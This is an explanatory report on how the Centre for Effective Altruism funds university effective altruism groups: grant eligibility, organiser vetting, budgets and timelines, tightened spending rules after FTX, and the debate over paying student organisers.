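# How the Centre for Effective Altruism funds university groups

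## What the grants are and how a group gets one

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a charity that supports the movement. It runs the EA Global conferences and an online forum, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2022). It also helps local EA groups, many of which are student-run clubs at universities. A typical university group holds talks and discussions and offers an introductory fellowship, which is a reading course for newcomers. CEA reported in October 2024 that organisers from 34 countries had taken part in its mentoring programme for university groups that year.

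CEA's Group Support Grants help university groups with their running costs. Most of the money goes on snacks, books and room hire. When the Centre for Effective Altruism (2025) announced that the grants would resume after a pause, it defended these purchases by saying that snacks raise attendance, that a group without a room may be unable to hold events, and that books let keen members learn more. It also said that too few groups had applied in the past.

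The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) funds university groups because it regards them as crucial to the growth of the EA community, and it hopes their members will choose careers in which they do a great deal of good. In *What has the CEA Uni Groups Team been up to* (2023), its university groups team argued that top universities have a high concentration of talent, but that most talented, altruistic and influential people study elsewhere. The team also thought that students at less famous universities are less likely to find EA without a group. This reasoning supports offering cheap support to groups at almost any university while giving closer attention to a few. Growth has since become an explicit target, and in *CEA is growing again* (February 2026), CEA's measures of success included the number of people who attend groups' introductory events.

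A Group Support Grant covers a group's expenses but never pays anyone for their time. Organisers are paid for their time through stipends, which have come from other programmes, some of which had other funders. In late 2023, for example, CEA suspended the stipends it had guaranteed to organisers of new groups but kept paying for groups' expenses.

### Who can apply

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Group Support Grants* allows any EA university, city or national group to apply for a grant. The group does not need legal status, and a university group does not need to register with its university. One person can apply on the group's behalf. CEA sets no upper limit on requests, but its default amounts range from $400 to $9,000 a year, depending on the group's size.

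CEA does not make these grants to groups in Russia, Iran or China (except Hong Kong). It also excludes groups that hold a Community Building Grant, which covers salaries and running costs at a small set of city and national groups. CEA confirmed in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* in March 2026 that other city and national groups remain eligible.

Groups devoted to a single cause, such as student clubs for AI safety (the effort to prevent harm from advanced artificial intelligence), cannot get a grant either. An EA group can, however, use its grant to run an AI safety fellowship. According to CEA's overview of its funding (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2023), it made some one-off grants to AI safety groups before it had a firm policy, then agreed to leave them to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that was also a major funder of CEA. The exclusion still stood when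 CEA updated the overview in January 2025 (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2025). By then, CEA had spun off its own support for AI safety groups as a new organisation, Kairos.

### Vetting the organiser

Every group needs a Funding Approved Organizer, an active organiser whom CEA vets before it assesses the group's budget. The group names this person in its application. People new to organising can qualify. Someone else, such as the treasurer, may submit the application and reports if the approved organiser agrees.

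Vetting starts with the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Funding Approved Organizer* form, which takes about an hour, or less for people who have been through an earlier CEA programme. Applicants mark which actions they have completed on a list of 28 that effective altruists commonly take, grouped under studies, activities, employment, donations and "other". They then pick out the ones that have most helped them to have an altruistic impact, and describe their experience of EA. References are optional, but CEA may contact a referee it already knows without telling the applicant first.

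Applicants then usually have a 20 to 25 minute interview about their knowledge of EA and their judgement about running a group. Some organisers skip the interview because they have taken part in CEA's mentoring scheme (the Organiser Support Programme) or once held a Community Building Grant, but they still fill in the form. According to CEA, about three quarters of the active lead organisers who apply pass the interview. CEA gives no dates or counts for that figure, which excludes applicants who are not leading their groups.

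The reasons the remaining quarter are rejected are not public. The closest evidence is from 2023, when CEA's university groups team said it turned down most unsuccessful applicants to CEA's mentoring programmes because they were not yet able or comfortable enough to discuss complicated EA ideas. If grant interviewers apply the same standard, a capable event organiser who has read little about EA is more likely to be rejected than a well-read applicant who has never run an event.

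CEA gives four reasons for vetting organisers: it can approve later grants faster once it has approved the person; organisers spend less time on its forms; one standard across several programmes is more consistent and therefore fairer; and it can explain its criteria more easily to its own funders. Vetting mainly saves time for groups that return for a second grant, since a new group has to fill in an extra form, do an interview and wait about two weeks.

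Published waiting times have not fallen since the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) introduced its system for vetting organisers in September 2023, when it called approved organisers "certified organizers". In early 2024, CEA said the average wait for a funding decision was 18 days, and promised groups with a certified organiser a result within three working days of certification. The average is now one month, and CEA promises only that groups with an approved organiser will wait less. Vetting may not be the cause, as staffing and the number of applications also affect the wait.

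### From budget to payment

The group draws up its budget in CEA's spreadsheet template, and CEA will not evaluate an application without it. Coloured cells flag any item above CEA's price guidelines, and the applicant either lowers the figure or writes a justification beside it. Applicants can also include expenses that the guidelines do not mention, with an explanation. CEA holds weekly office hours for questions about budgets. It advises first-time applicants to ask for no more than six months of funding, though the maximum is twelve, and warns that it is less likely to fund extras for them, such as a retreat.

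Groups apply online through the Effective Ventures Grantee Portal. Effective Ventures is the charity group that legally housed CEA until 2025, and CEA was still directing applicants to the portal under that name in October 2026. A group can apply before CEA has approved its organiser, but CEA will not process the application until the organiser is approved. If the budget is unclear or over the guidelines, CEA emails questions and sometimes asks for a call.

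Approval at this point is conditional on due diligence. The applicant fills in a form with bank details and answers to questions meant to prevent fraud, such as questions about conflicts of interest. The form is valid for two years, unless the group wants to change the person or account that receives the money. CEA then sends a grant agreement, and payment follows once the applicant signs it.

CEA can pay the money into an account that belongs to the university, the students' union, the group or the applicant. Most groups use a personal account, because a group account can be awkward to manage as organisers change. CEA suggests keeping the group's money in a separate personal account, and will pay into someone else's personal account only if the applicant is a minor.

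Once the money arrives, organisers log what they spend and keep receipts for anything over $500. They must ask before using the money for something else. CEA requests an interim report halfway through the grant and a final report within a month of its end. A group with about a fifth of its grant left, or less than two months' money, should reapply, but it has to file the final report on the old grant first.

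A group that wants to keep leftover money submits a new application within six weeks of the end of the grant, with a budget for the remainder. If it needs no more money, it requests $0. CEA expects groups to return money that they cannot use within six weeks. The rule was looser in early 2024, when CEA asked for a new application only if more than $200 remained and spoke of returning money that a group could not use within six months.

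### A timeline for a September start

Suppose a group in its first year wants money by the start of term on 1 September and follows CEA's advice to apply two months ahead. The dates below assume that CEA takes the full time it states for each step, or the average where it gives only an average, and that the organisers answer everything on the day it arrives.

| Date | Step | CEA's stated time |
|---|---|---|
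| 1 July | The organiser submits the vetting form; the group submits its budget and application | Two months before the group needs the money |
| 8 July | CEA sends an interview invitation and the interview takes place | Within 1 week |
| 15 July | CEA approves the organiser | Typically within 1 week of the interview |
| 1 August | CEA approves the grant, subject to due diligence | 1 month after application, on average |
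| 4 August | CEA sends the due diligence form | Within 3 days |
| 18 August | CEA sends the grant agreement | Within 2 weeks |
| 25 August | The money reaches a group in the UK or US | Within 1 week |
| 1 September | The money reaches a group in another country | Within 2 weeks |
| 1 December | Interim report | Halfway through a six-month grant |
| 28 February | The grant period ends | Six months after the start |
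| 28 March | Final report | Within 1 month of the end |
| 11 April | Last day to apply to keep leftover money | Within 6 weeks of the end |

A British or American group has a week to spare, while a group elsewhere has none. A new group may have to wait longer than the one-month average, because that average includes groups whose organiser CEA had already approved. It would be wise for a new group to start in early or mid-June.

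CEA's advice on lead times is inconsistent. At the top of its grants page, it tells groups to apply two months ahead and says the whole process can take up to seven weeks. Further down, it recommends applying at least five weeks ahead, or six to seven for a group without a "certified organizer". A group that needed money by 1 September and followed the five-week advice would apply on 28 July. At the speeds in the table, it would get the money on 21 September in the UK or US and on 28 September elsewhere. If it applied seven weeks ahead, the money would still arrive a week late in the UK or US.

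The two-month figure is the better guide, because the shorter ones seem to be left over from an older version of the page. CEA gave the same five-week advice in early 2024, when it matched the total processing time: 18 days for a decision, three working days for the due diligence form, a week for the agreement and a week for payment. Decisions and agreements have slowed since then, but the page still has the old sentence, including its outdated terminology.

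### Where applications stall

CEA says missing reports hold up many groups. The group is responsible for the report, as well as the person who received the money, so a new committee can have its application frozen over a report its predecessors never wrote. In its October 2024 review, CEA called incomplete handover a common problem that regularly hinders groups' long-term success, and it had hired a contractor to design handover templates. A group can also lose its only approved organiser. CEA does not normally vet a second organiser, but it makes an exception if the only approved one will leave within three months. A group whose organiser graduates in June can therefore put a successor forward from March.

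An organiser who fails the vetting must wait six months to try again. The group can continue its application only if another main organiser applies within two weeks. In the timeline above, a rejection on 15 July would give the group until 29 July. If the replacement applied on that last day, CEA would approve them around 12 August. Even if CEA approved the grant the same day it approved the replacement, the money could arrive as late as 5 September in the UK or US. A replacement who applied immediately would cause little or no delay.

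Some universities do not let groups keep funds in personal accounts, and payment into a university or students' union account can take much longer than CEA's usual one or two weeks. Payment can also take longer in some countries. CEA names India as the most common example and encourages groups outside the UK, the US and Europe to apply earlier, but does not say how much earlier.

### The 2025 pause and the end of Rapid Group Funding

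Groups could not rely on these times in June and July 2025. Effective Ventures, whose projects included CEA and EA Funds, was winding down, and *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025) gave 1 July as the target date for the two to leave it as one organisation. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2025) announced on 9 May that it would pay no grants from 1 June to 31 July, so that Effective Ventures could close its grantmaking systems and CEA could test the replacements.

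Groups that needed money sooner had until 23 May to submit a full application. That gave them two weeks' notice, and vetting alone takes about two weeks. CEA told groups that started late to do the vetting and the budget at the same time. It continued to review applications during the pause, but any group that missed the deadline had to wait until August for money. CEA expected the worst effects at universities with terms that start in or just after June and July, such as some in Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, South Africa, Brazil, India and Mexico. The EA Infrastructure Fund, then part of EA Funds, pays for projects that build the EA community and sometimes supports groups, but it could not pay out on new applications before August either.

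Payments restarted on 11 August, ten days later than planned. CEA prioritized university groups with August start dates and told the rest to expect their grants in late August or early September. The process has been stable since then, and CEA's grants page listed the same eligibility rules and steps in October 2026 as in January 2026.

CEA used the restart to close Rapid Group Funding, a separate scheme for urgent costs. Groups that CEA already knew and had funded before could apply for sums under $5,000 if they could submit all their receipts within a month of applying. CEA merged the scheme with its ordinary grants because it found that the average rapid application saved very little time over an ordinary one moved up the queue. A group that needs money urgently can now ask CEA to fast-track its Group Support Grant application, and can expect a first response within five working days instead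 of ten. Rapid Group Funding also reimbursed organisers for past spending, but CEA describes Group Support Grants as money for future expenses, so organisers who spend money before applying risk not being reimbursed.

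## What the money may buy, and how the rules have tightened

The Centre for Effective Altruism sets a price limit on most of what it funds. In October 2026 the limits were:

| Expense | Limit |
|---|---|
| Snacks and drinks | $6 per person per event |
| Meals | $20 per person per event, normally for one or two meals a semester |
| Banners and posters for a clubs fair | About $300 |
| Food for a clubs fair or a recruiting table | About $200 per event |
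| Room hire | About $200 per event |
| Two-night retreat (funded only sometimes) | $150 per person, at most one a semester |

CEA also pays for books about EA and for certain software and subscriptions, and it sometimes pays speakers' fees and travel. It will not pay for organisers' time, co-working space, housing, other living costs, visas, or stipends for students who attend an introductory fellowship.

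### Adjusting for place and size

These are San Francisco prices. CEA asks groups elsewhere to adjust them to the local cost of living, using recommendations in its budget template. It makes the same adjustment to its default yearly amounts, which are $400 to $1,500 for smaller groups, $1,500 to $4,500 for medium groups and $4,500 to $9,000 for larger ones. The grants page does not say how many members each size covers, so a new organiser has to guess which one applies.

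A group can ask for more than the guidelines allow if it justifies the item in its budget. For instance, it might explain that its university charges $350 for the only suitable room.

Suppose a group holds ten meetings in a semester for 15 people each, with snacks at the full $6 a head. It also buys one meal for 20 people and takes a stall at a clubs fair. The table's last column shows the same budget in a city where prices are 60% of San Francisco's, an illustrative figure.

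| Item | San Francisco | Cheaper city |
|---|---|---|
| Snacks: 10 meetings × 15 people × $6 | $900 | $540 |
| One meal: 20 people × $20 | $400 | $240 |
| Clubs fair: $300 for banners and posters, $200 for food | $500 | $300 |
| **Total for the semester** | **$1,800** | **$1,080** |
| Optional retreat: 15 people × $150 | $2,250 | $1,350 |
| **Total with the retreat** | **$4,050** | **$2,430** |

Even without the retreat, one semester costs more than $1,500, the top of a smaller group's range for a whole year. A group in a cheaper city would have the same problem, because the range falls along with the prices. To stay within $1,500 for two semesters, this group could go to one clubs fair, skip the meals and spend about $3.30 per person on snacks. The price limits apply to single items, and a small group that spends the maximum on every item will need a medium group's budget.

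### Why a new group would probably not get the retreat

Adding the $2,250 retreat would more than double the $1,800 request. CEA has a higher bar for retreats because they cost more and are often harder to organise, and it is also cautious about funding extras for first-time applicants. It doesn't say how likely approval is, but a new group would be asking for a retreat before it had reported on even one semester of spending. The group would do better to ask for the $1,800 first and apply for a retreat with its second grant.

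Retreats also took up a third of CEA's 2023 budget for Group Support Grants, according to *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats* (Farestvedt, 2024), a study written during an internship at CEA. Farestvedt examined the budgets and feedback surveys of 15 retreats. The median university retreat had 15 attendees and received $2,061, so the one in the table is about typical. But the amounts varied widely, and almost half of the retreats had received their money before the funder FTX collapsed in November 2022, when EA had more to spend. Venues accounted for about 60% of the cost on average, and two in five retreats charged participants a fee.

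CEA's caution towards new groups has a drawback. Farestvedt found that retreats usually did most for people who were fairly new to their group or had never been on a retreat, and a new group consists almost entirely of such people. But some of the benefit came from meeting more experienced members, whom a new group may not have. A joint retreat with an established group nearby might let new members meet them.

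### From lump sums to itemised budgets

The rules used to be less detailed. An early version, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Mentorship and Funding*, is undated, but it mentions Community Building Grants, so it must be from 2018 or later. CEA then expected most groups to need no more than £1,000 a year for running costs, although a group could in principle receive £10,000. It funded projects separately, such as retreats or an eight-week fellowship of weekly discussions or dinners. Each project needed a written plan, but CEA had no strong restrictions on the kind of project.

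CEA then became much more generous, most likely in December 2021, when its *EA Groups Newsletter* had the headline "New and improved funding for groups". Groups could now ask for a lump sum without working out a budget first. CEA suggested amounts from $3,000 a year for a small group to $12,000 for a larger one, and promised the money within two weeks in the UK and the US. It thought most groups could usefully spend more than they had been. Groups devoted to a single cause could apply too.

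Other money was also easy to get. In its *EA Groups Feb 2022 Newsletter* (2022), the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) offered groups cash in advance to book travel and accommodation for EA conferences, and said it would probably cover priority visa processing at around £250. The same issue reported that Yale's EA group had rented an office for the semester, without saying who paid. Groups took up the offer of money for their own expenses. The *CEA Groups Q4 21 and Q1 22 Update* reports that CEA funded 75 small group projects in the first quarter of 2022, up from 16 in the second quarter of 2021.

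CEA began tightening its rules in late 2022. The groups team stopped making conference travel grants in November, and members have since had to apply for themselves when they register. Newsletter headlines announced "new funding guidelines" in December 2022 and "Adjustments to group funding" in March 2023. CEA began certifying organisers in September 2023. By that November it no longer funded AI safety groups, and its grants were usually $2,000 to $8,000 a year (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2023). Every application now needs an itemised budget.

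| Date of the rules | Suggested amount per year |
|---|---|
| Probably December 2021 | $3,000 for small groups, up to $12,000 for larger ones |
| November 2023 | $2,000–8,000 |
| April 2024 | $2,500–4,500 for smaller groups, $8,000–9,000 for larger ones |
| January 2025 | $2,000–8,000 |
| January and October 2026 | $400–1,500 for smaller groups, $1,500–4,500 for medium, $4,500–9,000 for larger |

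The figures for November 2023 and January 2025 come from CEA's overview of funding sources, and the 2024 and 2026 figures come from its page about the grants. CEA may not have updated the two pages at the same time.

The fall from $2,500 to $400 at the bottom of the range may overstate the cut for some groups, because CEA had two sizes of group in April 2024 and now has three. A group that counted as "smaller" then may count as medium now, in which case it can still expect up to $4,500. The top of the range is $9,000 in both versions, a quarter less than in 2021. Groups in cheap cities may have lost more than the table shows, because CEA now adjusts the yearly amounts for the cost of living. In April 2024 it mentioned that adjustment only for the price limits.

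The price limits have changed less. CEA allowed $25 a head for meals in April 2024 and had cut this to $20 by August 2025. The snack limit was $6 in April 2024 and is $6 now, but CEA gave it as $5 in January 2026, which could have been a short-lived cut or a typing error. The retreat limit has stayed at $150. In August 2025 the page listing these limits mistakenly gave $15 a head for a two-night retreat, and CEA corrected it after a reader asked.

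Losing Open Philanthropy as an alternative funder may have mattered more to university groups than any of these changes. Its University Organizer Fellowship paid organisers and also covered group expenses, including shirts, equipment and food for one-to-one meetings. When the programme closed to EA university groups on 31 December 2024, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) told organisers that Open Philanthropy's money had been flexible, while CEA's own grants came with set amounts for specific expenses. Groups that disliked CEA's price limits could no longer go to Open Philanthropy instead.

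### The argument over free spending

By the spring of 2022 some people in EA had begun to worry about how freely the movement was spending. Three donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had each pledged billions of dollars. Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, recalled meet-ups a few years earlier where people had felt uneasy about eating in expensive restaurants. Now EA groups were paying for weekly restaurant dinners, and organisers heard that a free retreat was one of the most useful things they could run.

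Rosenfeld thought most of this spending was probably worth the money but worried about two side effects. The first was that students who disliked the spending would stay away. Rosenfeld was hearing more objections to EA's spending than to its ideas, some of them from committed group members. The second was that the money could distort people's judgement. A first-year student who starts a group focused on the long-term future may get paid work, free travel and free dinners, and then has little reason to question the ideas that come with them. Rosenfeld had met several organisers who were not convinced of those ideas but pursued the funding anyway. The incentive is clear even without this evidence, which Rosenfeld said was anecdotal.

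Some of the replies defended generosity. One commenter had been put off, when first getting involved, by EA's reluctance to pay for retreats, student groups and dinners, which looked like people acting the part of altruists without working out what would do the most good. Another pointed out that a thrifty group might refuse to pay for a bigger table at a student fair even if it would bring in more sign-ups. Thrift can also keep out people from low-income backgrounds. And a few hundred dollars of food is money well spent if it brings in one student who goes on to an unusually valuable career.

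That last argument can justify almost any bill, as other commenters noticed. One described an EA party where hundreds of pounds' worth of food went to waste. Someone replied that recruiting people to work on the long-term future was worth so much that such a sum hardly mattered. The first commenter answered that if recruitment is worth that much, the wasted money should have been spent on it. I don't think the thread's expected-value reasoning offers a good reply, because the more recruits are worth, the more is lost by wasting money that could have gone towards recruiting them.

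Another commenter had seen organisers start from the sensible rule that a meeting should not spend half an hour trying to save $10 on a food order, and extend it until nobody would spend a few hours to save thousands. CEA's price limits address this carelessness, since a group must now explain a $40 dinner before buying it. They do less to address the harder question of whether a $20 dinner achieves anything. Rosenfeld's post included a suggestion that would at least address that question, which was for groups to publish rough estimates of the costs and benefits of their retreats, socials and book giveaways.

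### Why CEA tightened the rules

CEA has explained some of the changes, mostly on administrative grounds. It moved conference travel to individual applications so that its events team could see how many travel grants each person received in a year. It also gave administrative reasons for vetting organisers and for leaving AI safety groups to Open Philanthropy.

The Centre for Effective Altruism has given no such reason on its grants page for the lower meal limit or the lower default amounts. The most obvious possible explanation is the collapse of FTX, which ended one of EA's largest sources of money. When the Centre announced cuts to its conferences and other events, it cited the FTX situation, a fall in the funds available to Open Philanthropy, and the growing number of other projects competing for grants. The groups team depended on the same funder and may well have faced the same pressure.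 The December 2022 newsletter announced the new guidelines for groups in the same headline as advice about FTX, though monthly newsletters often combine unrelated items.

The collapse of FTX is a weaker explanation for the later changes. CEA cut the meal limit at least 17 months after the collapse, and its funding overview still gave the old range of $2,000 to $8,000 in January 2025. By then Open Philanthropy had stopped taking applications from EA university groups, and CEA expected to make more grants as a result. CEA may have reduced its default amounts to spread its budget over more groups, but this is a guess from the timing, as is any link to the free-spending debate. The newsletter of May 2022 advertised advice on how to discuss EA funding, but that doesn't show that the debate led CEA to tighten its spending rules.

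CEA seems to want more applicants. In August 2025 it complained of too few applications, called small grants a good use of its money, and urged every group without other funding to consider one. A default that starts at $400 may even encourage very small groups to apply, since they could have taken the old figure of $2,500 to mean that the grants were not for them. They still have to decide whether $400 is worth the work of an hour-long form, an interview and a spreadsheet.

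## Who has paid student organisers for their time

Group Support Grants cover event costs such as pizza, but not the time organisers spend preparing. Between 2018 and 2024, some organisers could be paid for that time through other programmes. CEA ran the first, and Open Philanthropy took over most of the work in 2022. When Open Philanthropy stopped, CEA did not bring back part-time pay.

### From yearly grants to salaried jobs

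The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began paying organisers through Community Building Grants in 2018, and some of the recipients ran university groups. By 2021 it had many regrets, and it admitted that making grants for only a year at a time had made it hard for organisers to plan. Some grantees had found this very stressful, because they could lose their income and a career they cared about if they fell short of standards that CEA had never made clear. Others had only part-time funding and needed a second job.

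CEA launched the Campus Specialist programme in autumn 2021 to replace these grants at universities. It employed each Campus Specialist for at least two years to build up the group at one of its "focus universities". Someone with no work experience would start on $66,900 to $80,000 in the US, or £42,200 to £46,300 in the UK, and could spend 30% of their working hours on other projects. Because these were full-time jobs, CEA offered current students a paid internship instead.

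The salaries were small compared with CEA's estimate of what the work was worth. CEA hoped that the best specialists would each help about ten people a year into careers worth $2 million a year to the world. It valued ten such careers at around $80 million over 40 years, after steeply discounting later value. It said the true figure would be several times lower, because some of those people would have found such careers anyway. Even a tenth of $80 million would cover a specialist's salary a hundred times over, so the case for paying people depended much less on the salary than on whether one organiser could change that many careers.

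### Why CEA withdrew in 2022

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) closed the programme within a year. It explained that its groups team had tried to serve new university groups, established groups at focus universities, and city and national groups all at once. Demand for basic support at the focus universities had more than tripled in a year, and the head of the team had spent so much time hiring that they had too little left to visit campuses. Organisers had asked for more management, but CEA's weekly remote calls helped them less than it had hoped.

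CEA also worried that if it seemed to be in charge of the whole field, other organisations might not try anything new. It thought this had already happened to some extent at the focus universities.

A survey in January 2022 supported the decision. CEA asked full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate the usefulness of 13 kinds of support from CEA and 8 from other sources, on a scale from 1 to 7. CEA's support averaged 4.2 and the rest averaged 5.1. CEA warned that it had divided its own work into smaller pieces, which may have lowered each score, and that some of its retreats were meant for less involved organisers. It added that a low average may be fine if a service is very useful to a few people and easy for others to ignore.

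The sample was tiny, though CEA did not say how many people answered. It gave total scores of 246 points for its own support and 201 for the rest. At those averages, there were about 59 ratings of CEA's services and 39 of the others, or roughly five per service. One organiser rating everything from CEA two points higher could have closed about half the gap. But in a separate survey, organisers at less developed focus university groups also rated CEA lower, at 4.8 compared with 5.4 for the others.

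CEA described the change as tactical and said it still thought the work could be very valuable. It sent organisers who wanted pay to Open Philanthropy, which had just launched two fellowships partly for this purpose.

### What Open Philanthropy paid

The University Organizer Fellowship was much broader than the programme it replaced. Open Philanthropy would pay students or non-students, part-time or full-time, at any university in the world, to run groups about EA, AI safety, forecasting or several other subjects. In August 2022 Bergal and Zabel, who worked on the fellowship at Open Philanthropy, reported that the funder had offered money to 47 of the 78 organisers it had evaluated directly. Bergal cared most about whether organisers were open-minded and understood their subject, and thought that ambitious organisers with a weak grasp of the ideas could do more harm than unambitious ones.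 The other new scheme, the Century Fellowship, offered a few people at the start of their careers over $100,000 a year for two years.

Zabel wanted to pay organisers more than before. She was fairly confident that raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it made a group five percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of average. For someone working 10 hours a week for 30 weeks, the raise would cost $4,500 a year, so Open Philanthropy would be paying $90,000 for each additional very strong group. Zabel was not sure that higher pay would have that large an effect, but called it an experiment worth trying for a few years.

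In November 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism listed the fellowship's full-time rates as $45,000 to $80,000 a year for American undergraduates. Open Philanthropy reduced these in proportion to the hours worked, so few students earned close to that much. By December 2024 it quoted part-time pay by the hour, and the top rates had fallen. The table converts the 2023 figures to hourly rates, assuming 40 hours a week all year.

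| Part-time organisers | November 2023 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| US undergraduates | $22–38 an hour | $21–27 an hour |
| Other US organisers | $29–46 an hour | $25–32 an hour |
| UK undergraduates | £15–23 an hour | £15–19 an hour |
| Other UK organisers | £17–27 an hour | £18–23 an hour |

According to Open Philanthropy, most of its grants went to people, largely students, who worked 15 hours a week or less. Full-time organisers in the US typically started on $5,500 to $7,000 a month, plus $10,000 a year for health insurance. Groups could also get flexible grants for expenses, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year. The largest of these were several times the size of CEA's usual itemised grants.

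CEA still paid some students in this period. Its University Group Accelerator Program, a mentoring scheme for new groups, offered each main organiser $1,500 a semester for 5 to 7 hours a week. Over a 15-week semester, that is $14 to $20 an hour, less than Open Philanthropy's lowest rate for American undergraduates. CEA told anyone working longer hours to apply to Open Philanthropy, where a student doing 10 hours a week could expect at least $3,200 a semester. In the same month, CEA warned that the $1,500 might not continue, and it suspended these stipends soon after.

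### The two decisions of December 2024

On 10 December 2024, Open Philanthropy announced two separate changes, both taking effect at the end of that month. It would move EA groups to CEA, and it would end stipends for undergraduates, whatever their group was about.

Rose (2024) wrote in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that the programme was moving to CEA mainly because CEA suited it better. Small grants to student groups take a lot of effort to make well, and Open Philanthropy's team had a growing range of other work. CEA already mentored organisers and ran retreats for them, so it knew more about what was happening on campuses. Rose thought Open Philanthropy had been an "okay home" for the programme but was not set up to be an excellent one.

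The decision to end undergraduate stipends, which Rose called difficult, was a judgement about pay itself. AI safety groups stayed with Open Philanthropy and could still get money for food, retreats and sometimes offices, but their undergraduate organisers could no longer apply for stipends. On 21 January 2025 Rose corrected the announcement, which had overlooked graduate students. Open Philanthropy would continue to pay them at groups outside EA, because paying graduate students is less unusual and their time is on average worth more elsewhere. Graduate students running EA groups were still excluded, as they had lost access to the fellowship when EA groups moved to CEA.

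Stipends already awarded generally ran to the end of the academic year. Rose said that neither change reflected a lower opinion of student groups.

### What the surveys found

Open Philanthropy surveyed the organisers it funded, and Rose reported that stipends had on average made them more motivated, more effective by their own account, and willing to put in more hours. Some would not have organised at all without the money. Rose described the overall effect as substantive but not enormous. Organisers also said that other students often disapproved mildly to moderately of the stipends, and some organisers were reluctant to mention them. Organisers' own views of stipends were mixed.

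Rose gave no figures for any of this, not even the number of people surveyed. Organisers who want to keep their stipends also have an incentive to say that the money helps, and they can only guess how many students stayed away because of it. A better test would have compared the hours and attendance of similar groups with and without paid organisers.

Rose was also influenced by how rarely student groups in other fields pay undergraduates to organise part-time. Members of an EA or AI safety group already have to explain some unconventional ideas, and Rose did not want them to have to defend their pay too. On this point, Rose cited Rosenfeld's 2022 post on free spending in EA. Rosenfeld had since joined Open Philanthropy.

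This was a change of approach from 2022, when Zabel recognised that paying organisers well might look like a frivolous use of money, but preferred to explain unconventional decisions openly rather than avoid them for fear of disapproval.

### Was it a mistake to stop?

Oliver Habryka argued in a comment under the announcement that if stipends are cost-effective, refusing to pay them in order to look frugal wastes money, because getting the same results another way will cost more. He also thought organisers would find the new policy harder to explain to newcomers. Instead of saying that they were paid because it was a good use of money, they would have to say that EA's principles favoured paying them but the funder had given in because outsiders found it strange. Habryka expected this to damage EA's reputation more than the stipends had.

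Zach Stein-Perlman replied that the argument was circular. He said Open Philanthropy would be betraying its principles only if it believed the change made things worse overall, and it evidently believed the change made things better, taking into account the effect on how people see the groups. Habryka answered that this kind of reasoning can be used to excuse almost anything, including telling people something false about EA's principles because they will act better if they believe it.

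Stein-Perlman is right that the calculation should include the effect on potential members. The group loses out when a student walks away from its stall on hearing that the person running it earns $25 an hour. Habryka's worry about honesty would be more convincing if Open Philanthropy had hidden its reasons, but Rose published them, and an organiser can repeat them to anyone who asks.

David T, another commenter, questioned whether the stipends were cost-effective. The surveys suggested that paid organisers do more, but did not show that the extra work is worth the cost. Most student societies get similar work from volunteers. An organiser's main job is to attract people to an altruistic project, which may be harder for someone unusually well paid by campus standards. Habryka conceded that he was inferring the cost-effectiveness of stipends, partly from conversations in which Open Philanthropy's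 staff had rated university group funding above most of their other grants. Their ratings are weak evidence about stipends, since group funding also includes food, retreats and full-time staff.

David T's distinction affects how much each extra hour of organising costs the funder. Suppose a student would volunteer for six hours a week but works ten when paid $24 an hour. The funder spends $240 a week and gets four extra hours, at $60 each. If another student could not organise at all without the money, the same $240 pays for ten extra hours, at $24 each. Stipends therefore add much more organising time per dollar when they go to people who could not otherwise afford to organise.

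The Centre for Effective Altruism set out its own plans the same day, and the organisers who replied were also mainly concerned about those people. One, who had set up a group alone, said a part-time grant from Open Philanthropy was the most important thing that made it possible. Without the grant, this organiser would probably have had to find a job, despite not being in particular financial difficulty, and feared that only well-off students would be able to run groups in future. A second commenter guessed that few applicants had asked for money mainly because of hardship. A third pointed out that paid work is common among students, citing a 2024 survey in which 56% of full-time British undergraduates had jobs, for an average of 14.5 hours a week. This commenter added that students also sit on committees unpaid, though usually for only two to five hours a week.

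A commenter called Jason proposed, as a compromise, keeping stipends for organisers in financial need and capping them at what students at their university normally earn. Need could mean receiving need-based financial aid or giving up a paid campus job to run the group. Part of Jason's argument was that running a group helps people get jobs at EA organisations, so unpaid organising gives an unfair advantage in hiring to students whose families can support them.

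This seems the strongest of the proposals, because it would direct money towards people who need it to organise, and a campus-level wage should attract less disapproval. But it would be awkward to run. Jason had American undergraduates in mind and admitted that the test would be imperfect even for them. CEA supports groups in dozens of countries with different systems of student aid, and it would have to ask applicants for financial information that some would rather not give.

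### What CEA took on and left open

CEA had already taken over the pay of two full-time university organisers from Open Philanthropy in the summer of 2024. It had no application form for more full-time posts, but invited people who wanted one to get in touch. It thought paying part-time organisers could be valuable, especially alongside mentoring, but did not take this on, citing the downsides Rose had described and its own lack of capacity. Its university groups team had about three and a half staff and two assistants in October 2024. CEA said it would investigate, and hoped to publish more by the summer of 2025. The head of the team, Joris Pijpers, agreed that some organisers probably depended on stipends and said the important question was how many.

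As of December 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) does not appear to have published who has paid student organisers for their time. Its *Organizer Support Program (OSP)* page for autumn 2026 says the mentoring scheme pays no stipend and asks anyone whose ability to apply is affected by this to get in touch. CEA seems to be planning for organisers to be unpaid, since its early 2026 job advert, *Program Manager, Global Groups*, describes support for volunteer organisers as the key to growth.

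There may be more money at the universities where CEA works most closely with groups. In 2024 it chose ten for a pilot programme of intensive support, among them Harvard, Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge. In *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program*, the CEA Groups Team, Joris and colleagues (2024) mentioned expanding its grantmaking and making organising a more rewarding long-term career as possibilities. In October 2026 *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, a listings site that CEA runs, listed a post for a "CEA University Organizer Fellow" at EA Cambridge. The title suggests that CEA now has its own fellowship for organisers at one or more pilot universities, but doesn't show whether students can hold the post part-time.

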